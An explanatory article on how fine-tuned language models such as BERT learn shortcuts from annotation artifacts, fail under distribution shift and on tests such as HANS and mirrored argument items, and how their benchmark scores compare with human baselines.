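# How fine-tuned language models fail outside their training data, and how their benchmark scores compare with human performance

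## Fine-tuning, test sets and distribution shift

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of general text to predict words from the words around them. This training is called pretraining. Researchers commonly then fine-tune the model for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, by training it further on thousands of examples labelled with the correct answers. They measure its accuracy on test examples held back from training. From 2018 on, these scores rose quickly, and on several tasks they passed the scores of people who had taken the same test. Yet the same models often failed on examples of the same task that came from other sources. These results raise the questions of what a high test score implies about accuracy on other data and what a comparison with a human score means.

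Fine-tuning for a single task is an old method in the field, but it is still widely used. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the predictor in each of 24 recent research papers with a commercial model that worked from a prompt, meaning written instructions with no change to the network's weights. The prompted model did as well as the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the researchers had trained their method on their own labelled data. For sorting text into fixed categories, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are at least as accurate as prompted ones, at a tenth to a hundredth of the running cost.

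### The recipe that BERT made standard

The usual procedure goes back to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. They pretrained a network on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by masking words and training the network to predict them. This requires no human labeling because the masked words are the correct answers.

Fine-tuning then needs very little new machinery. Every input begins with a special marker, and the network's last layer produces a vector *C* of *H* numbers at that position (*H* is 1,024 in the larger BERT, which has 340 million weights in all). On top of this goes a classification head, a matrix *W* with one row for each of the *K* labels, which starts from random values. The probability of label *k* for input *x* is

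$$p_\theta(k \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})_k$$

where the softmax turns *K* raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. With three labels the head adds 3,072 weights. Training then minimises the cross-entropy over the *n* labelled examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct label. Gradient descent reduces it by adjusting all 340 million weights, including the pretrained ones. Devlin and colleagues went through each dataset three times in batches of 32, which meant about 37,000 updates for their largest task (about 393,000 examples). They started each task from the pretrained weights with a new head, so each task had its own model. Each run took at most an hour on a single Google accelerator unit.

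The loss falls whenever the network puts more probability on the given label, whatever the reason. The loss contains no definition of the task, so the labelled examples are the only specification of the task in training.

### Natural language inference and gold labels

Many of the experiments on this subject use one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford NLI corpus, SNLI, by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking them to write one sentence for each label. Their instructions used this example, with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

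| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In the last row, the sentences about dogs in a field and pets on a couch contradict each other only if both describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same boat, but neutral if they could be about different boats. They resolved this ambiguity by tying every pair to a single photo.

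For each test pair, four more workers chose a label without seeing the one chosen by the worker who wrote the pair. The label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, which the dataset counts as correct. All five workers agreed on 58% of the pairs, and about 2% had no majority and were left out of the scoring. An individual worker's label matched the gold label 89% of the time, which slightly overstates agreement because the worker's own vote helped decide the gold label. Accuracy on such a test therefore measures agreement with a majority opinion, and nobody should be expected to score perfectly.

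In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman repeated the exercise with premises from ten genres, including government reports and telephone calls. Their dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs and is the large task in the BERT calculation above.

### Two distributions

Write *P* for the process that produced a dataset, including the source of the premises, the workers, their instructions and any filtering. Write *Q* for some other process that yields examples of the same task. The in-distribution accuracy of a model *f* is its expected accuracy under *P*, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same quantity under *Q*:

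$$\mathrm{acc}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y\}\big]$$

Researchers usually make a test set by collecting one pool of examples and splitting it randomly into training and test sets. The test examples are then a fresh sample from *P*, so the test score is a good estimate of accuracy under *P*. With 10,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise, but it still would not measure accuracy under *Q*.

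Theory only weakly links a model's accuracy on its training distribution to its accuracy on another distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that the known guarantees bound the difference between the two accuracies by some distance between the distributions. When two sources of text have little in common, that distance can be close to its maximum, so the guarantee allows almost any drop in accuracy.

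The accuracy a model loses under distribution shift therefore has to be measured, and it depends on the choice of *Q*. MultiNLI has a mild shift built in, because five of its ten genres appear only in the development and test data. BERT scored 86.7% on the familiar genres and 85.9% on the new ones. This small drop doesn't show that BERT would handle a larger shift, because the same pool of workers wrote the examples for both sets of genres under the same kind of instructions, and any habit they had when composing a contradiction would carry over. Williams and colleagues trained an earlier network, ESIM, on MultiNLI and tested it on the photo captions of SNLI. It scored 72% on MultiNLI's own test sets, for familiar and new genres alike, but 61% on the captions. The captions were not inherently harder, since ESIM reached 87% on them when it was trained on captions.

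Miller and colleagues compared accuracy under *P* and *Q* for more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. On many pairs of datasets, the two accuracies were almost perfectly correlated. But on tissue scans from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its fine-tuned NLI models "tend to generalise, but not everywhere".

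### How a shortcut scores 98%

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right label on most training examples but is not the rule that defines the task. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by position.

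In NLI data, the word "not" predicts the contradiction label. Linzen (2020) explains in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that a worker who has to contradict "the man is sleeping" can simply insert "not", but workers rarely do this when writing an entailment. The correlation doesn't hold in English at large, where "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping". A random split copies the correlation into the test set.

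An in-distribution test reveals little about this. Suppose, for example, that a task has two equally common labels, and that a shortcut agrees with the true rule on 98% of items under *P* and on 50% under *Q*.

| What the model has learned | Accuracy under *P* | Accuracy under *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 100% | 100% |
| The shortcut | 98% | 50% |
| The true rule, with random slips on 2% of items | 98% | 98% |

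In a test set of 1,000 items from *P*, the true rule and the shortcut give different answers on about 20, and only those items can distinguish them. If every gold label is correct, the true rule scores 100% and the shortcut about 98%. But someone who sees only a score of 98% cannot tell whether it belongs to the middle row or the bottom row, and those rows differ by 48 points under *Q*. Label errors also narrow the gap between the true rule and the shortcut. If 5% of gold labels are wrong at random, the true rule scores 95% and the shortcut 93.2%, with a chance error of about three quarters of a point on each score.

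The training loss does not help much either. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two labels has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. One that follows the shortcut and puts 98% on its answer has a loss of −0.98 ln 0.98 − 0.02 ln 0.02, or 0.098. The shortcut alone therefore achieves 86% of the possible reduction in loss. The true rule could bring the loss to zero, so there is some pressure towards it, but all of it comes from the one training example in fifty that the shortcut gets wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) write in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that the loss then gives "little incentive" to learn anything more general.

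A network with millions of weights can also remove the remaining 0.098 by memorising the exceptions, after which the true rule has no advantage in the loss. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, produced this outcome in a linear model simple enough to analyse. One input feature always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, matched the label on 90% of training items, and they multiplied its value by ten. The other 298 features were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified every one of them correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored under 40%, worse than chance, even though the first feature still always equalled the label.

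Puli and colleagues explain the model's use of the shortcut by the size of the weights. When some linear rule fits all the data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy tends towards the smallest weights that still classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. The shortcut needs only a small weight, because its feature is large. The model can then classify the exceptions with weights built from their own noise patterns, which raise the margin on those examples in proportion to the number of features *d* and disturb the other examples only in proportion to √*d*. The proof needs the shortcut to be the larger feature, which Puli and colleagues arranged by hand, so it does not follow that every fine-tuned language model ends up this way. The proof does show that a perfect cue in the training data is not enough to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Puli and colleagues also found that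 losses which push all examples towards the same margin reduced shortcut use on real image and text tasks, which suggests that the choice of loss is part of the cause.

Newer pretrained models have the problem too. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three models that already followed instructions, then discarded the weakest components of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. On a dataset of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap due to a shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning introduced much of the shortcut.

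### Scores beside people

Researchers compare models on leaderboards, public tables that rank systems by their score on a fixed test. The organisers usually keep the gold labels private and score the predictions that researchers submit. One of the best-known leaderboards is for GLUE, a benchmark of natural language understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Leaderboards often also include a human baseline, the score that people obtained on the benchmark's task.

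Benchmarks estimate human performance in different ways. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 examples per task. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), the human answer to each item is the majority vote of five workers. The choice of method can change whether a model scores above or below people. On SWAG, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a sentence, BERT scored 86.3%, compared with 85.0% for an expert and 88.0% for a baseline from five annotations. Both human figures came from only 100 items, so each has a standard error of more than three points, and I would not conclude from either comparison that BERT or people did better.

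Suppose a careful person takes the invented test above, applies the true rule and gets 4% of items wrong by mistake. The person scores 96% under both *P* and *Q*, while the model with the shortcut scores 98% under *P* and 50% under *Q*. A leaderboard with test data from *P* would rank the model above the person. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) warned about this sort of case in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they wrote that nominally human-level scores may exaggerate what fine-tuned models can do on the underlying task.

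Models and people also prepare differently for these tests. A fine-tuned model has trained on up to hundreds of thousands of gold labels from the process that generated the test, which exposes it to the annotators' unwritten conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan describe a hate-speech dataset in which the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. It is the gold label for 150 test posts, but their prompted model, which applied the name literally, assigned it to 85. A person given only the name would presumably make the same mistake. Šuppa and Kopčan blamed unstated conventions for 18 of the 34 test sets on which prompting fell short, but spelling the conventions out recovered only 2.5 points on average, so other things must account for much of the gap. Linzen proposed rerunning the human comparison after giving people as much exposure to a dataset's quirks as the models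 get.

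## A near-human score on argument comprehension that came from word cues

BERT scored within three points of people on a test of argument comprehension after fine-tuning on only 1,210 examples. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT could reach most of that score when given the answer options without the argument. When they rebuilt the test so that the wording of the options no longer indicated the correct answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

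### The task and the score

People who argue usually leave an assumption unstated. Someone who says "it is raining, so take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is bad. Argumentation theorists call this assumption a warrant. The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and it has to pick the one that leads from the reason to the claim. The other warrant leads from the same reason to the opposite claim.

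| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Alternative warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

If every other search engine redirected to Google, people couldn't really avoid it, and Google would look like a harmful monopoly after all.

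Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built the dataset from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. Crowd workers first wrote the alternative warrant, which explains how the reason could support the opposite claim. Workers then edited it as little as possible to make it support the original claim. The smallest edit is often to add "not", which is probably one source of the word cues that Niven and Kao found.

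Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger BERT 20 times from different random seeds. The best run scored 77.0% on the 444 test items, 2.8 points below the human score of 79.8%. The best score of 20 runs partly reflects luck, and the median run scored 71.2%, 8.6 points below the human score. Niven and Kao attribute the human score to untrained people, but Habernal and colleagues report it as the mean for all 173 participants in an online survey, some of whom had formal training in reasoning. Those with extensive training averaged 90.9%.

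### How much the word "not" gives away

Among the items that BERT reliably got right, Niven and Kao noticed that certain words in the warrants, above all "not", seemed to drive its choices. They defined three measures of how useful such a word is. Let $T_j^{(i)}$ be the set of words in warrant *j* of item *i*, where *j* is 0 or 1. Let $y_i$ be the number of the correct warrant and *n* the number of items. The applicability of a word *k* is the number of items in which it appears in one warrant and not in the other:

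$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j:\ k \in T_j^{(i)},\ k \notin T_{1-j}^{(i)}\big]$$

Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is the correct one:

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\exists j:\ k \in T_j^{(i)},\ k \notin T_{1-j}^{(i)},\ y_i = j\big]$$

Its coverage is the share of all items to which it applies, $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$.

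A rule that picks the warrant containing "not" when only one does, and otherwise guesses, has an expected accuracy of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \xi_k(\pi_k - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The table applies this formula to Niven and Kao's figures. The applicability counts are approximate because the published coverages are rounded.

| Data | Items | Productivity | Coverage | Applicability | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
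| Training | 1,210 | 65% | 66% | 799 | 60% |
| Validation | 316 | 62% | 44% | 139 | 55% |
| Test | 444 | 52% | 77% | 342 | 52% |
| All | 1,970 | 61% | 64% | 1,261 | 57% |

The word "not" predicts the right answer fairly well in the training data but hardly at all in the test data, so it cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not". To measure the cues' joint effect, they trained and tested BERT on the warrants alone. With no argument to comprehend, BERT still scored 71.2% in its best run and 67.5% in its median run.

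Adding the reason back raised the best run to 75.0%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73.2%. Niven and Kao add these gains of about four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%. That sum is shaky because it uses only the best runs, and the median fell to 57.4% when the reason was added. It is sounder to compare the median for the warrants alone, 67.5%, with the median for the full input, 71.2%. Cues in the warrants may not explain that difference of nearly four points.

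The survey participants, who answered ten questions each, had no comparable help. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that systems, unlike people taking the test, can find spurious correlations between training and test items.

### A mirrored test

Because the alternative warrant leads to the opposite claim, Niven and Kao could cancel the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the other warrant as the correct answer.

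| Part | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | As above | Unchanged |
| "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" | Correct | Wrong |
| "All other search engines redirect to Google" | Wrong | Correct |

The new test set contains both versions. If "not" appears in only one of the warrants, that warrant is right in one version and wrong in the other. The same is true of any other word that appears in only one warrant, so every such word has a productivity of exactly one half. A model that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and scores 50%.

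BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50.5% on this test and a best score of 53.3%. This is stronger evidence than the warrants-only result because the model had the whole argument in its input. If BERT still got about 71% of the original items right, it must have got only about 30% of the mirrored ones right, which means it mostly chose the same warrant after the claim was reversed.

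Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems about right for BERT as fine-tuned on these 1,210 examples, but it doesn't settle whether BERT could learn the task from better data. When Niven and Kao also added negated items to the training data, BERT scored above chance. They attribute this to cues that combine words in the claim with words in the warrant, but leave the details to a later paper.

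### Guessing inference labels from one sentence

A year earlier, two groups had found similar cues in natural language inference datasets. The label is supposed to depend on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word sequences in the hypotheses. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a recurrent neural network on the hypotheses alone.

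| Dataset | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Poliak and colleagues tested their network on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses crowd workers wrote.

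Single words often predicted the label. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" had the contradiction label, as did 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Instrument" had the entailment label 90% of the time, and "tall" had the neutral label 93% of the time.

These words come from how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. Most of the photo captions describe an activity, and a worker can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep. Many of the photos show dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. For an entailment, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument", and for a neutral sentence they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this. Every SNLI worker saw an example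 about two dogs in a field, with "animals outdoors" in its entailment and "to catch a stick" in its neutral sentence.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different models seem to write in similar ways.

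### From an available cue to a used one

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that the hypothesis contains a usable cue, so a high score does not prove comprehension. Whether a model trained on both sentences relies on that cue needs a separate test.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The 21-point gap suggests some reliance, but a model that reproduced the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored 100% on the easy items and zero on the hard ones. The full model must have used the premise a good deal to reach 72.7%.

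In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models ignore the premise. They took SNLI items that a classifier could solve from the hypothesis alone or from simple word patterns, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put the girl in a green field, which contradicted it, and the new premise put her in the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise would keep its old answer.

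RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, gave the new correct label on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was highest when the edit changed a contradiction to an entailment (90%) and lowest when it changed a neutral pair to an entailment (42%). So the model generally used the premise, but the paper's title is too sweeping given the 42% accuracy on neutral pairs that became entailments.

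How much models depend on such cues varies by dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with one from an unrelated item, which should turn an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Fine-tuned models did so between 47% and 82% of the time on MultiNLI, at least 97% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, and above 97% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test on which partial inputs are highly predictive. The strength of a cue in the data therefore does not reliably predict how much a model will depend on it. However, a model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would also pass this test.

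### Balancing the data

If uneven word counts cause the problem, one remedy is to balance them. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) tried this on COPA, a test in which the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For each training item, the researchers wrote a second one with the same two options and a new premise that made the other option correct. They tested BERT on the original test set, which they split into easy items, which a model could solve from the options alone, and hard items, which made up the rest.

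| BERT's training data | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COPA | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| Balanced COPA | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |

BERT lost its advantage on the easy items and did slightly better on the hard ones. A balanced training set of the original size gave almost the same overall score, so the extra data does not explain the result. This result is much more favourable to BERT than Niven and Kao's, and suggests that BERT had used the cues because they were available but did not need them.

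Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this approach cannot remove every spurious correlation. In their example training set of four short reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Such a model relies on word pairs instead of single words, which is also how Niven and Kao explain what happened when they trained on negated items.

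Balancing the pairs as well would remove the signal, because each two-word review in the example would have to appear with both labels. Any dataset would lose its signal if the balancing extended to combinations as long as its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal.

They also doubt that data should be completely balanced. Readers constantly rely on what is usually true, such as that people are pleased to receive a gift, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data could not learn such defaults. Filtering out easy items can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues note that if one deletes the contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

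These arguments apply mainly to training data, and Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can still remove some spurious correlations. Models aren't trained on the test set, so mirroring it does no harm as long as the full input still determines the answer. A mirrored test set can rule out particular shortcuts, though it cannot prove comprehension.

Schwartz and Stanovsky propose training models on richer contexts, letting them abstain, and using few or no task examples. Elazar and colleagues' results complicate the last proposal. GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of MultiNLI items with a swapped premise when given only instructions, but on 62% when the prompt contained nine solved examples, even though its ordinary accuracy rose. Larger interventions can work, though. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises to the fine-tuning data of another model, T5, the share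 of answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 89.3%.

### Leaks in newer benchmarks

The wording of answers in recent benchmarks can still reveal which ones are correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its current version offers one true and one false answer to each of 790 questions. A classifier given only six surface features of each answer, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Negation helped most. Relying on it is partly legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial, but it still lets a model gain points without knowing the facts.

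HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, was far worse. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly by length. In BoolQ and PIQA, two older question-answering datasets, the six features revealed very little about which answers were correct. Namjoo and colleagues offer a filter that removes the most revealing pairs, leaving 476 of the 790 in TruthfulQA. The filter targets only the six features, so a stronger classifier could still find other cues.

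*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) used such a classifier, a language model fine-tuned on the answer options without the questions. The classifier scored 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%, and 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without seeing the image or the question. The paper suggests that this problem is getting worse because language models are increasingly used to write the wrong options.

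Some of this success may involve real ability. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason before answering sometimes work out the missing question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a soda can listed with styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers from the list that the question is about recycling. *BenchMarker* therefore also asks models to reconstruct the question, and flags an item only if they pick the right option but get the question wrong.

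Current models still benefit from the old cues in MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on items with every noun deleted. The seven that answered directly kept 36–70% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI during pretraining, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items that no model could have seen. After the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in the MultiNLI style than on items written to avoid its cues. The advantage reversed when they deleted function words, such as "not", instead. This suggests that the models relied on shortcuts in the wording rather than memory. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept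 about as much of its performance on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%). However, it was tested on only 400 items from each dataset, and one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

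## HANS: inference models tested where word overlap misleads

Besides cues within a single sentence, such as "not" in a hypothesis, a model can exploit word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. When every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the premise usually entails it, so a model could answer "entailment" whenever the words match, without using their order. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set in which the words always match and the right answer depends on the grammar.

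### Three heuristics

HANS targets three rules that McCoy and colleagues call heuristics, which often give the right label but are not valid. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of words from the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any run of its words that forms a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

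| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | MNLI training pairs that support it | MNLI training pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

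The heuristics are nested, so the counts for lexical overlap include those for subsequences, which include those for constituents. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer on 89% of the training pairs it applies to, and the other two are right on about 95% of theirs.

The 261 exceptions are roughly one in every 1,500 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic, because a model could learn a separate rule for missing negations and keep the heuristic for everything else.

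Because the exceptions are so rare, an MNLI score also reveals little about whether a model relies on the heuristic. If exceptions are as rare in the 9,815-pair MNLI development set as in training, the set contains six or seven of them, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The strict overlap rule cannot have helped the models much either, since it covers only 0.6% of the training pairs. They probably learned a looser association, in which shared words make entailment more likely and complete overlap is the extreme case.

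### Thirty templates

McCoy and colleagues generated the test pairs from templates, with five for each heuristic where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where the Ns are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. Filling it in gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", which doesn't follow, because it was the lawyer who ran. Each of the 30 templates produced 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

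The templates also let the researchers rule out some other reasons for a wrong answer. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. Some templates need a verb that can take a whole clause, as "believed" does in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". For these templates, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction.

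HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear. For example, "The judge helped the actor" doesn't rule out "The actor helped the judge", but a reader would normally assume the second sentence is false. The models still predicted one of MNLI's three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

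### Four models with the same weakness

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines phrases by following a parse tree. The fourth was the smaller version of BERT, then one of the best models for the task.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
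|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the heuristics mislead, nine of the twelve accuracies are below 10% and the highest is 16%. Guessing would give 50%.

On passive sentences, BERT accepted the hypothesis whichever way round the nouns were. It scored 100% on pairs where the first sentence implies the second, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". It scored 0% on pairs where it doesn't, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". A test with only the first kind of pair could have made it look as if BERT had mastered the passive.

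BERT did better on a few constructions. In examples like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", it correctly judged about half the time that the sentence does not entail "The senators ran". Yet it scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause, as in "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" and "The doctors resigned". It may have learned that a clause right after "if" or "unless" is doubtful without learning how those words affect the rest of the sentence.

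### Why the split by label matters

BERT's average accuracy over all of HANS is 55%, and the other three models score between 50% and 51%. Accuracy broken down by label shows that the models are not guessing, even though these averages are close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

| Who or what answers | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
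| A rule that always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| BERT | 97% | 12% | 55% |
| Crowdworkers | 75% | 77% | 76% |

Random guessing and strictly following the word-overlap heuristic would give the same average accuracy on HANS, but BERT's behaviour is much closer to the heuristic. BERT scored 84% on MNLI, which has three labels, so it doesn't answer "entailment" for every input. Something about the HANS pairs led it to that answer, and they all have complete word overlap.

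To find out whether the test was too hard, McCoy and colleagues gave part of it to people. They recruited 200 crowdworkers, each of whom judged 57 pairs from HANS and ten very easy control pairs, such as two identical sentences. They excluded everyone who got a control wrong. The remaining 95 averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

Nangia and Bowman found 92% accuracy on MNLI among workers from the same service, so HANS is harder for people too. But the 76% on HANS probably understates what a careful reader can do, because the crowdworkers who passed the controls spent about nine seconds on each pair, and the linguists' score suggests that most pairs have a clear answer.

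The crowdworkers' errors were balanced, with 75% accuracy on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are unlikely to have caused those errors. That seems right for the errors overall, but particular sentences could still mislead people in this way. In a 2001 experiment, some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin, the mistake that the subsequence heuristic predicts.

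### Adding the missing examples

To test whether the models failed because MNLI contains so few counterexamples, McCoy and colleagues retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and ESIM scored at least 99%. Both also scored 0.3 points higher on MNLI than before. The Decomposable Attention model still scored only 26% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, as expected of a model that cannot use word order, and its MNLI score fell by six points.

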